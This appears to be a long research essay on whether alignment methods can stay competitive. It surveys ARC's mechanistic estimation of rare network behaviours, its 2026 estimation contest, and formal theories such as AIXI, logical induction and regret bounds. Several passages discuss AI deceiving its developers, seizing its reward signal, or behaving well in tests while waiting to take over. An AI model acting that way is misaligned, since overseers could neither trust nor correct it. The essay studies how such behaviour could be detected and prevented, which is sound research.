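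Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to deal with rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has probability p, the variance is about p, so the principle allows a squared error of ε²p. With p = 10⁻¹⁸ and a budget of 3 million runs, the permitted squared error is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of only 10⁻³⁶, so it satisfies the principle even though it is useless. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

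One of its examples shows why it doesn't guarantee more in general. A circuit has 100 input bits, but only ten of them affect the output, and by chance it returns 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%. Once an explanation has identified the ten bits, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. If there is time to check only 512, the estimator does only a little better than sampling.

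### A limit on the cost of finding the explanation

An explanation that exists but that nobody can find is of no use to a developer. ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle therefore adds a limit on the search. For every training algorithm T, there should be an explaining algorithm E with

Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

Both algorithms receive the same random seed, which fixes the network's initial weights and the random choices made in training. T produces the weights θ, while E follows the training and produces the explanation π. The estimator must then be as accurate as before, on average over seeds and contexts.

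This inequality is a competitiveness requirement. Suppose training takes 10²⁴ operations. If the work of explaining grew as the square of the work of training, it would take 10⁴⁸ operations, more than any developer could ever perform. If E takes exactly as long as T, the total time is double that of training alone. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

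The inequality is looser than that remark suggests, because the O allows any constant factor. An explaining algorithm that always took fifty times as long as training would satisfy it, with a tax of 5,000%. Even a constant tax of 100% fails Christiano's sublinear criterion and is the most he expected developers to pay. ARC's remark is persuasive about what the world should be willing to pay, but a developer with a careless rival might still refuse to pay it.

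If the estimate is used only to train the model, the finished model takes no more compute to run than any other of its size, which is an advantage over many other safety measures. But the inequality leaves out the compute needed to run the estimator repeatedly during training, and the resulting model may also be less capable. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that a model trained this way might use some of its capacity to avoid rare dangers at the expense of other aspects of performance.

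Limited compute is also why ARC does not require the estimator to check that the explanation is true. ARC calculated that checking could multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, perhaps a trillion for a large model. It did not expect anyone to have enough compute for this, so the estimator may trust what E produces, and the guarantee of accuracy comes from the way E works. Christiano applied the same test to ARC's research, writing in a comment on *Returning to ARC* that ARC was prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training.

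### Early experiments and random products

ARC's first experiments on rare outputs, which Hilton describes, used language models with one to four layers and at most about a million parameters. The "catastrophe" was the model choosing an arbitrary word, such as "tree", as its top prediction for the next word. The researchers picked words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

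Their best method for using the model's internals split its final internal state into two parts and recombined parts from different runs. With n runs this gives n² combinations, and sorting avoids checking them one by one. The rival methods used *importance sampling*, which changes the distribution of inputs to make the rare word more common, then corrects for the change. For example, an input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much.

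Importance sampling performed best, followed by the method based on internals, and both did better than naive sampling. Hilton still expected black-box methods to fail in the worst case. A trigger might depend on a hash function, which is quick to compute but extremely hard to reverse, so a search over inputs would be unlikely to find it. Someone who could see the relevant branch inside the network might be able to remove it without finding the trigger. These experiments could not test that possibility because their best white-box method used only the last layer.

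ARC then turned to simpler problems that it could study mathematically. One is to estimate the probability that a random direction in n-dimensional space lies on the positive side of each of k random planes. This probability is the average of a product of k factors, each 0 or 1. ARC's algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time and after each step replaces the result with the best polynomial approximation of low degree. It then calculates the average of the final polynomial exactly. The allowed degree is the largest d for which n^d is no more than the budget of 1/ε² runs, so with 100 dimensions and a million runs it is 3.

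ARC has extended this approach to several other averages of random products. One is the probability that random true-or-false values satisfy a random logical formula. Another is the permanent of a random matrix, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. None of these problems involves a trained network, and ARC solved them without using an explanation π.

### Random networks

The most complete result is for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for networks with random, untrained weights. The algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates its average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

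A single unit shows how an average output can be calculated without running the network. Suppose the unit adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, where the inputs are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If the unit then replaces negative values with zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from 10,000 random runs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

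Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer exactly normal. *Cumulant propagation* calculates statistics called cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how the distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking cumulants up to order K makes the squared error shrink in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the number of units in a layer.

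For a fixed number of layers, sampling reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes O(n/ε²) time when ε² is no larger than about 1/n² and the units apply polynomial functions. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, these expressions come to 10¹² and 10⁹, so the algorithm is about a thousand times faster, ignoring constant factors.

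The experiments used the more common units, which set negative values to zero, in layers 256 units wide. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000, and with four layers, by a factor of 10 to 100. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants of order four. The theory predicts that wider layers would restore the advantage. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to make the code fast.

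The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. That many runs would nearly always miss an event with a probability of around one in 570,000, but the algorithm estimated such probabilities with a relative error under 30%. ARC needs this kind of advantage, though the network tested here had no learned behaviour.

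The estimates were also used to train a network with layers eight units wide to imitate a random network with layers 16 units wide. Training minimised the estimated difference between the two networks without running either on examples. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. In alignment-tax terms, that is a small development tax on a toy problem.

### The contest of 2026

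In 2026 ARC and the competition company AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms. ARC conceded that its methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 units and allowed about as much arithmetic as 65,000 ordinary runs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best-performing methods tended to be variations on sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that one team's improved sampler scored 23 times better than the analytic estimator the team had started with. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3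 at 32, where the method was also unstable.

Width has the opposite effect. In the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, a participant compared a simple second-order analytic method with plain sampling that used the same amount of arithmetic. The figures are the analytic method's squared error divided by that of sampling, so a value below 1 means the analytic method was more accurate.

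| Layers | 64 units wide | 256 units wide | 1,024 units wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

In the comparison, sampling is limited to twice as many runs as a layer has units, or 512 runs at a width of 256. With the contest's much larger budget, sampling keeps getting more accurate, while a second-order method has some error that more computation can't remove. An estimator can therefore be more accurate than sampling at one budget and much less accurate at another, which is why ARC's principle requires it to match sampling at every ε.

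AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, to help methods like ARC's. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, described a third-order cumulant method that ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November.

The entries that combine both approaches may be the most useful to a developer. One team in the census calculated average activity at the sixth layer from the weights and used it to correct for random variation in its samples, which reduced the error by a factor of 2.39. Such a method would not satisfy ARC, because it still assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones, but it lets ordinary testing use less compute.

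Phase 1 is evidence that ARC's principle is hard to satisfy for deep networks, even random ones. It doesn't refute the principle, because the principle concerns the best estimator that exists, and Wu and colleagues had already listed deep networks as an open problem.

### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network begins with random weights, so a method for random networks is the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation each time training changes the weights. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the statistics it ignores are small. Training can make a few of those statistics very important, and the explanation would have to identify them.

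By the end of 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the weights after that layer. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. Leading AI systems have billions of times as many. For most of the larger AlgZoo models, including one with 432 parameters, ARC would regard a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling as a major research breakthrough. In August 2026 Christiano still called explaining these models a huge milestone that ARC had yet to reach.

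The missing part is a general way to record the structure that training creates. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the organisation's best guess involved some form of compression, but that it did not fully understand a single non-trivial example. He expected good toy examples to be very valuable and said that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Even a good theory of explanations might not work on a finished network. If the network's behaviour were as hard to work out from its weights as cryptographers think a scrambled program's can be from its code, no computationally feasible analysis of the weights would explain it. ARC proposes to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

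Selection by chance creates a similar difficulty. Suppose a training algorithm tries a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. Someone who sees only that network may find no short explanation for its high average, but an algorithm with access to the selection process can record how it happened.

Because the method depends on observing training, a developer would have to build the explanation during the original training run. Someone who downloads a finished model could add one later only with a detailed record of its training or the means to repeat it.

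Wu and colleagues use inputs that follow a known formula, but nobody has a formula for what people will type into a chatbot. Analysing a network cannot show how often people ask for help with homework or relationships, so someone has to collect examples. ARC accepts this because gradient descent may have shaped a model to fool its developers, while nothing has shaped the world's data for that purpose. It would therefore use samples to learn about the inputs but still analyse the model mechanistically. For example, if inputs followed a normal distribution with an unknown average, one could estimate that average from samples and then calculate the model's expected output from its weights. ARC had spent very little time on the harder cases.

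### Matolcsi's critique

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. His greatest concern was how to decide which facts need an explanation. Given the word "Barack", the language model GPT-2 predicts "Obama". The reason lies in American history rather than in the network, so anyone explaining the network has to accept this pattern as a brute fact about its data. But if brute facts are allowed, "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to" might be accepted as one too, and the explanation could then miss deception by the model.

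Matolcsi also saw a danger that explaining a network would take more computation than training it. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected them. By ordinary standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them. An algorithm that looks for the best explanation might therefore try to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never did. It could use up far more computation than training took before reaching anything relevant to deception. ARC needed a rule for dividing the algorithm's effort between things to explain, and Matolcsi thought ARC had no good plan for finding one.

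Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed, and that it now aimed to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For example, the rules of chess and the two players' networks should be enough to derive how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. ARC takes only facts about outside data as given, and prefers simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of a network. The claim "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favors simple facts would not assume it.

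ARC also now wants a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that helps with any typical question about the network, instead of separate explanations for selected questions. This explanation would leave out countless accidental details, which the estimator would work out when someone asked about them and was willing to use more computation.

This is a good answer to the worry about where to draw the line, at least for pure computation. It is a weaker answer for the gravity example, which concerns facts about the world. Christiano accepts that ARC still has to decide which of those facts to model, and hopes ARC can learn roughly the same ones as the AI by training on a similar prediction task. The new plan also requires a much more complete explanation with the same limited compute. Christiano acknowledged that the plan made ARC's agenda look far more ambitious and moved the difficulty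 to its earlier steps.

A complete explanation would still leave open what counts as a catastrophe. One reader of Christiano's essay argued that nothing inside a network can settle whether its behaviour serves people's purposes. Christiano suggests using the estimator to calculate the probability that an incident would look horribly wrong if somebody investigated it. That probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the takeover would also deceive the investigators. He thought basing the estimate on a hypothetical investigation with all AI systems shut down could reduce this danger, but called the result "far from bulletproof".

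### Christiano's odds

When Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026, he described its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first, which he thought very likely to be true, is that every computational phenomenon, including the behaviour of a large language model, has a good explanation. The second, much riskier bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. This is the informal version of Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)). He took some optimism from the history of mathematics, in which people have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand, but he still rated the second bet at "less than 50-50".

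He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include efficient, automatic explanations of models trained on real data, and answers to questions about the models' behaviour that no practical amount of sampling could settle. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. He thought that if the approach was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months, between February and August 2027.

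## Whether a theory of ideal agents can state the requirement

ARC precisely limits the computation used to explain a network, with Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)), but the principle this limit belongs to depends on the undefined word "mechanistic". Ideal-agent theory, by contrast, tends to define its agents exactly but often ignores how much computation they need.

A mathematical statement of the competitiveness requirement needs four parts:

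- a measure of resources, such as computing steps, data or money,
- a benchmark, meaning the class of rival systems,
- a definition of "aligned", and
- a bound on how far the aligned system may fall behind.

One can put them together as follows. For every system b in the benchmark class there is an aligned system a such that

performance(a) ≥ performance(b), and

cost(a) ≤ (1 + ε) × cost(b).

The statement doesn't work if any part is missing. For example, every b passes without a definition of "aligned", because it can be compared with itself, and without a measure of resources, a could take longer than the age of the universe.

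### AIXI and its computable version

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, in 2000. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI treats every computer program q that could produce these observations and rewards as a possible environment, and gives it a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Let R_q(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns in environment q up to some fixed time. AIXI follows the policy that maximises

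V(π) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) R_q(π).

The sum that defines AIXI includes programs that run forever without producing the next observation, and no algorithm can always identify them. Nobody can therefore compute AIXI, even with unlimited resources, so there is no figure for the resources it needs to put into the requirement. AIXI can still serve as an upper bound on performance, since no agent has a higher V.

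AIXI also does not define "aligned". It maximises the reward it receives, regardless of who supplies it or why. It will seize control of the reward signal if that yields more reward than doing its task, much as the planner in Christiano's first failure story controls the cameras.

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, comes closer to stating the requirement. It considers only agents whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps of computation per action. It performs at least as well as any of those agents for which there is a short enough proof that the agent never overestimates its future reward. This supplies a resource, a benchmark and a bound on performance. The problem is AIXItl's computation time, which *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives as of the order t·2^l, whereas each of the agents it considers takes only t.

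With l = 100, the overhead factor 2^l is about 10^30, and 100 bits is only a dozen characters of text. A small network with a million 16-bit weights takes up 16 million bits, and 2^16,000,000 has 4.8 million digits. Yet if l stays fixed while t grows, 2^l is a constant, so a theorist who ignores constants would write AIXItl's running time as O(t).

### The fastest algorithm for everything

The same thing happens in a simpler setting. *Universal Search* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains Leonid Levin's method for finding a factor of a number. The method lists all possible programs and spends half of its computing time on the first, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, until one outputs a factor. If the fastest factoring program is number i on the list, the method takes at most about 2^i times as long as that program. This multiple doesn't depend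 on the number being factored, but if i is 1,000, it is about 10^301.

Hutter wanted to get rid of this multiple. His algorithm starts from a formal specification p* of the problem, which may be a slow program that solves it. Three processes then share the computer:

- One uses 10% of the time to go through all possible proofs, looking for a proof that some program p computes the same function as p* within a time limit t_p.
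- Another uses 10% to calculate these time limits for the input x.
- The third uses 80% to run whichever program has the lowest limit so far, starting again with twice the allowance each time it fails to finish.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5·t_p(x) + d_p·time(t_p, x) + c_p,

where time(t_p, x) is the time needed to calculate the limit itself, usually very little, and d_p and c_p do not depend on x.

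Hutter illustrated this with the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The school method takes about 2n³ operations, and Volker Strassen's method takes a multiple of n^2.81. In 2002 nobody knew whether a method with n² log n operations existed, but if it did, Hutter's algorithm would take at most five times as long on large enough matrices, even before anyone discovered it.

The matrices would have to be very large to make up for c_p, which Hutter puts at

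40 · 2^(L+1) · O(L²),

where L is the length in bits of the proof about p. A proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, gives roughly 10^309 steps before any hidden constant. The training run that Scher and colleagues would make the legal maximum takes 10^24.

Christiano's sublinear test rules out the factor of 5 but allows c_p, which is strange because in practice many applications could tolerate the factor of 5, while c_p makes the algorithm useless. The factor of 5 fails the test because it adds an overhead of 400% that never shrinks, and Hutter could reduce the factor only to slightly more than 4. The constant c_p passes because it becomes a vanishing share of a large enough project. Hutter openly called his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and offered the paper as a warning about O notation, in which 10^42 counts as O(1). He hoped that better theorem provers would shrink the constants.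 AI systems do now find long proofs without listing every possible one, but his theorem gives no time limit for such a prover.

The paper also bears on the requirement's benchmark. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Hutter avoids this difficulty by competing only with programs that have a proof of correctness and a time limit. A requirement to match "the best that anyone could build by any means" could run into the same difficulty. Christiano avoids it in another way, by naming one concrete unaligned benchmark.

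The other is the definition of "aligned". Hutter notes that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, so somebody would first have to write a program, however slow, that computes what an aligned AI should do in every situation. For large enough inputs, Hutter's algorithm would then compute the same results at no less than about a fifth of the speed of the fastest provably equivalent program.

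### Bounded optimality

Orton (2023) observes in *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives* that many theories of decision-making define optimal solutions that nobody can feasibly compute or find. Researchers who study bounded rationality ask instead what it means to act as well as possible with limited time, memory and knowledge.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave an influential answer in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They ask which *program* is best on a given machine, whereas earlier theories defined the best *action*. The environment keeps changing while the program computes, so a program that finds a perfect answer too late gets a low score. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that runs on the same machine has higher expected utility.

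This is a hard standard to meet exactly, since rewriting one slow instruction could be enough to beat a program. Russell and Subramanian therefore relaxed it. Let V*(p, M, n) be the lowest expected utility of program p on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine running k times as fast. The program p is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every program p′ and every n > n₀,

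V*(p, kM, n) ≥ V*(p′, M, n).

Running the program on a machine k times faster makes up for whatever the program lacks, and the same k is enough for all complicated environments. If k = 3, the program needs three times as much computation as its best rival, which is a tax of 200%. Leike's method also expresses lost performance as extra computation.

This definition is the easiest in this section to turn into Christiano's requirement. We would add the condition that p belongs to 𝒜, the set of aligned programs. A strict version would limit k to 1 + ε, while a sublinear version would let k depend on n and require it to approach 1. The only term left to define would be 𝒜.

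Three mismatches would remain between the formula and what a developer needs to know. First, the definition scores both programs by the same utility function, but Christiano compares systems with different goals. One could handle this by choosing a utility function that measures the intermediate goals he considers, such as income or security.

The benchmark is also stronger than necessary. It includes every program that could run on the machine, even ones no one will ever find. Gradient descent does not find the best possible program, so an aligned AI could fall well short of this benchmark and still match every real competitor.

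The more serious gap is that k accounts only for the computation needed to run the finished program, and finding that program could take any amount more. In Hubinger's terms, the definition covers performance competitiveness but leaves out training competitiveness, which is what worried Wei Dai. The running time of Hutter's algorithm does include its search for a program, and that search is what makes c_p so large.

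### Logical induction

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied how limited computation affects belief. Somebody who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can reasonably be unsure whether it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, and a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

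Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced this standard with one that a computer can meet. The shorter version, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, builds it from these definitions:

- A *pricing* gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1. The price is what one pays for a share worth $1 if the sentence is true.
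- A *market* is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, …, one for each day. The prices stand for the reasoner's probabilities.
- A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of growing sets D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ …, where Dₙ holds the theorems proved by day n.
- A *trader* has a strategy for each day, which turns that day's prices into orders to buy and sell.
- A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings, given the theorems proved so far, rises without limit over time but never falls without limit.

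A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means roughly that the trader can work out its strategy for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n.

Suppose the market keeps charging 50 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7". A trader can sell one share for each n. About a tenth of the shares will cost it $1, so it makes an average of 40 cents per share. If it limits how many bets it has open at once, it can never lose more than a fixed amount, and its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor cannot keep making this mistake, so it must eventually charge about 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better.

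The definition's benchmark is the class of all efficient traders, and its bound resembles the sublinear test. A trader that risks a limited amount can win only a limited amount W from the market, so its average winnings over n days, W/n, fall to zero as n grows. But W can be arbitrarily large. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that one can change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor, so the prices could be nonsense for the first billion days. The criterion alone therefore doesn't guarantee good prices on any particular day, and a developer would have to use the inductor on a particular day.

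The traders have to be efficient, while the market only has to be computable and may take far longer to run than any trader it resists. This is like letting an aligned AI use any amount of computation and then finding that it keeps up with rivals whose computation is limited. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast it learns, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

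For any single trader, one can find prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The algorithm is inefficient because it combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and looks for such prices for it each day. AIXItl, Levin's search and Hutter's algorithm get their guarantees in a similar way, by working through a whole class of programs or proofs. This makes it possible to prove that they keep up with every member of the class, but it also makes them need much more computation than any one member. An aligning recipe would have to avoid this by starting from the products of research that others have already done.

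A logical inductor also does not act. It assigns probabilities to sentences and has no goals, so "aligned" does not apply to it until somebody builds an agent that uses it.

### Regret bounds

Vanessa Kosoy of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) wants a mathematical theory of agents that learn with limited resources. In her learning-theoretic programme, she starts from AIXI and tries to fix its faults, the first being that it is uncomputable.

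AIXI does best on a weighted average over all environments, which does not guarantee that it does well in the one it is actually in. Kosoy prefers guarantees that hold in each environment separately. The usual form in learning theory is a limit on *regret*, the reward an agent loses because it had to learn. In an environment μ, let R_μ(π, T) be the expected total reward of policy π over T steps. The regret of π is

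Reg_μ(π, T) = max over π* of R_μ(π*, T) − R_μ(π, T),

where π* may be any policy, including one designed by somebody who knew μ in advance. An agent can learn a class of environments if there is a function f such that, for every μ in the class,

Reg_μ(π, T) ≤ f(T), and f(T)/T → 0 as T → ∞.

This has the same form as Christiano's sublinear test, with lost reward in place of extra cost. If f(T) = 10√T and each step is worth at most 1, the agent may lose up to 10% of the possible reward in 10,000 steps and 1% in a million. Unlike the logical induction criterion, a regret bound with a known f limits how much an agent can lose by any given time.

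A low regret bound also implies a form of performance competitiveness. Regret is measured against the best policy for the environment, so an agent with low regret does nearly as well as any rival pursuing the same rewards. Such a bound is hard to prove for environments like the real world, and Kosoy has described several obstacles.

One difficulty is *traps*, actions that an agent can never undo. Suppose that in one environment, button A gives a reward of 1 at every later step and button B gives 0 forever, while in another environment the buttons are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in must press one of the buttons. However it chooses, even at random, its expected regret over T steps is at least T/2 in one of the two environments, so f(T)/T cannot go to zero. Most regret bounds therefore apply only to environments without traps. This is a severe limitation for alignment,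 because a successful AI takeover is a trap, and irreversible failures like it are the ones Christiano most wants to prevent.

Another obstacle is that some facts are short to state but take very long to learn. An environment that gives a reward only for the right 20-bit password is barely longer to describe than one without a password, but there are about a million passwords to try, and each extra bit doubles that number. A bound based only on the environment's simplicity will therefore fail. The real world is also more complicated than any model an agent can feasibly use, partly because it contains other agents. Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism* deals with this by letting an agent hold a set of probability distributions and plan for the worst one.

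Regret counts steps of experience and leaves out the computation behind each step, so Kosoy treats computational efficiency as a separate aim. She wants a class of environments rich enough to describe the real world, in which an agent can find a good policy and learn with low regret, all in polynomial time. This is a great improvement on AIXItl but a much weaker condition than competitiveness, because an algorithm that squares the amount of computation still runs in polynomial time.

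CORAL's funding proposal mentions competitiveness as a possible result of the theory. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy expects that a theory of how learners exploit the structure of the world will either explain why deep learning works or lead to "alternative competitive algorithms with strong theoretical guarantees". The laboratory had two researchers at the time and was seeking money for a third.

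Kosoy has also gone further than the other theorists towards a definition of "aligned". In 2023 she proposed to call an AI aligned if it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function U, calculated with the user's own beliefs β. For an AI with policy π, this means roughly that

E_β[U | π] ≥ max over π′ of E_β[U | π′] − ε.

Preferring the user's beliefs to better ones is less odd than it may seem, because β is only the starting point. An AI that begins with the user's beliefs and then sees more evidence can end up knowing far more than the user, in a way the user would endorse.

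Under Kosoy's definition, an AI that serves its user badly out of incompetence is not aligned, because a better policy was available, whereas Christiano counts an AI that buys the wrong fruit as aligned but mistaken. If π′ ranges over the policies that any AI could carry out with the same resources, then Kosoy's definition of "aligned" already contains a good part of the demand for performance.

The definition is not yet usable. It assumes that the user has a utility function and that an AI could infer it from the user's behavior. Kosoy hopes to score each possible goal by how well it explains the user's success at achieving it, with a penalty for complicated goals so that "do exactly what this person did" does not score highest. In 2023 she still called the plan informal, and she left open whether its overhead would be small or whether someone might prove that a large overhead is unavoidable.

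| Theory | Resources | Benchmark | "Aligned" | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | none | every policy, on average | undefined | no loss |
| AIXItl | time and program length | agents within the same limits | undefined | no loss, at about 2^l times the cost |
| Hutter's fastest algorithm | computing steps | provably equivalent programs | whatever the specification contains | five times the cost, plus huge constants |
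| Asymptotic bounded optimality | machine speed | every program on the machine | undefined | a machine k times as fast |
| Logical induction | limited for traders only | efficient traders | undefined | finite total loss |
| Learning-theoretic programme | experience, with polynomial computation as an aim | best policy for the environment | informal proposal | sublinear regret, mostly without traps |

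### Whether "aligned" needs a definition

In the 2017 discussion where Christiano described his recipe for alignment, Kosoy argued that nobody could consider the problem solved without a mathematical theory that defines both advanced AI and aligned AI and proves that a particular algorithm is aligned. She would accept a precise conjecture with a great deal of evidence in place of a proof. Another participant credited Kosoy with the point that nobody knew what an "aligned version" of an algorithm meant, and concluded that researchers would not be able to tell whether they were succeeding until an AI had turned on them.

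Taylor replied that they would notice some kinds of failure, such as never getting a clearer idea of an aligned version or failing to solve increasingly complicated toy problems.

Christiano rejected the premise. He argued that people worry about powerful AI for particular reasons, and that if none of those reasons applied to a system, there would be nothing left to worry about. He granted that an AI waiting for its chance to seize power makes some informal analysis unreliable, since it would behave well in every test. But he thought other informal analysis could rule out such an AI, for instance by tracking what the training process optimises and checking that nothing has been optimised to mislead the people watching.

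Kosoy asked whether he could really imagine such a system without a mathematical theory behind it. She argued that people cannot predict the actions of something smarter than they are, so they have to know in the abstract that it will not attempt anything harmful. She doubted that anything except mathematics could provide that knowledge. She allowed one exception, an AI that runs entirely in encrypted form with the key kept far away. People could trust the encryption without understanding the AI, but such an AI could not protect anyone from other, malicious AIs.

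Christiano's example was a system that people expect to be intelligent only to the extent that it imitates intelligent humans. If it imitates a trustworthy person and has no other source of intelligence, there may be no reason to expect a takeover. Kosoy answered that such a system would be merely human, and that a learning algorithm used to build it might subtly distort the person's values. Christiano conceded that nobody knew how to build it, let alone how to make it competitive with the best systems trained by reinforcement learning.

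Given that concession, the example shows that one can have grounds for trusting a system without a general definition of "aligned", but not that one can have them for a *competitive* system. The leading models of 2026 begin by imitating human writing, but developers then train them heavily by reinforcement learning. This gives them abilities that don't come from imitation, so the reasons for concern return.

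Kosoy's argument is strongest for claims about every possible method. Nobody can prove that all AI designs have a competitive aligned version, or that one design has none, without defining exactly what an aligned version is. The argument is weaker as a claim about recognising a single success, since people judged some bridges safe long before they had a theory of structures. Kosoy would presumably reply that the comparison fails because an AI, unlike a bridge, might try to pass inspection.

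Christiano's standard also has a weakness, because whether there is "no remaining reason for concern" depends on who has looked for reasons and how hard. His worst-case search has the same problem, since a method passes until somebody thinks of a plausible failure story. It also has no formal definition of "plausible" or of egregious misalignment. ELK comes closer to a definition by requiring that a system never give an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another, but it leaves readers to judge what counts as "unambiguously knows".

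People would still need to use judgement even with a formal definition. Kosoy has compared an alignment proof with a proof that a security protocol is sound, which does not protect against someone using their birthday as a password. The proof reduces the problem to a set of assumptions, and someone has to decide whether those assumptions are true and whether the definition captures what they wanted. She has since said that her group would want to test its assumptions both in theory and on scaled-down models before building anything powerful. Kosoy and Christiano thus both rely on informal judgement. Kosoy's approach has the advantage of confining it to a written list of assumptions that critics can attack one at a time, while Christiano's lets researchers start comparing how competitive training methods are before anyone has agreed on a definition.

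Logical induction is some evidence that a vague standard can be made precise. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that not knowing what would count as a satisfactory solution had been a major obstacle in their field. Researchers had listed properties that a good reasoner should have, but had no single principle behind them. Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve such properties. They designed their criterion to satisfy only two: a computer can carry out the reasoning, and no efficient trader can exploit it. The other ten turned out to follow. Nobody has found a comparable criterion for alignment. The logical case was easier in one respect, because proofs eventually settle which bets were right.

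A narrower definition may be enough for some purposes. The theorems on doubly-efficient debate contain all four parts for one limited notion of honesty, which is giving the answer that a procedure based on human judgement would give. They measure work in computing steps, use that procedure as the benchmark, and bound how much more work the honest debater does. To state Christiano's requirement, they would need to use an unaligned AI as the benchmark instead.

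## Whether designs built from ideal-agent theory could compete, or need not

Logical induction is far too slow for practical use, as its inventors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledged. They and their colleagues studied ideal agents to learn how intelligence works, and hoped this would help in designing AI systems whose reasoning people could follow. Such systems might be fast even if the idealized algorithms behind their design are too slow to run.

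### The case for understanding first

In 2017, Taylor, who had helped write one of MIRI's research agendas, described the intuitions behind this work. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, confirmed to her that they were similar to some of his main reasons for pursuing it.

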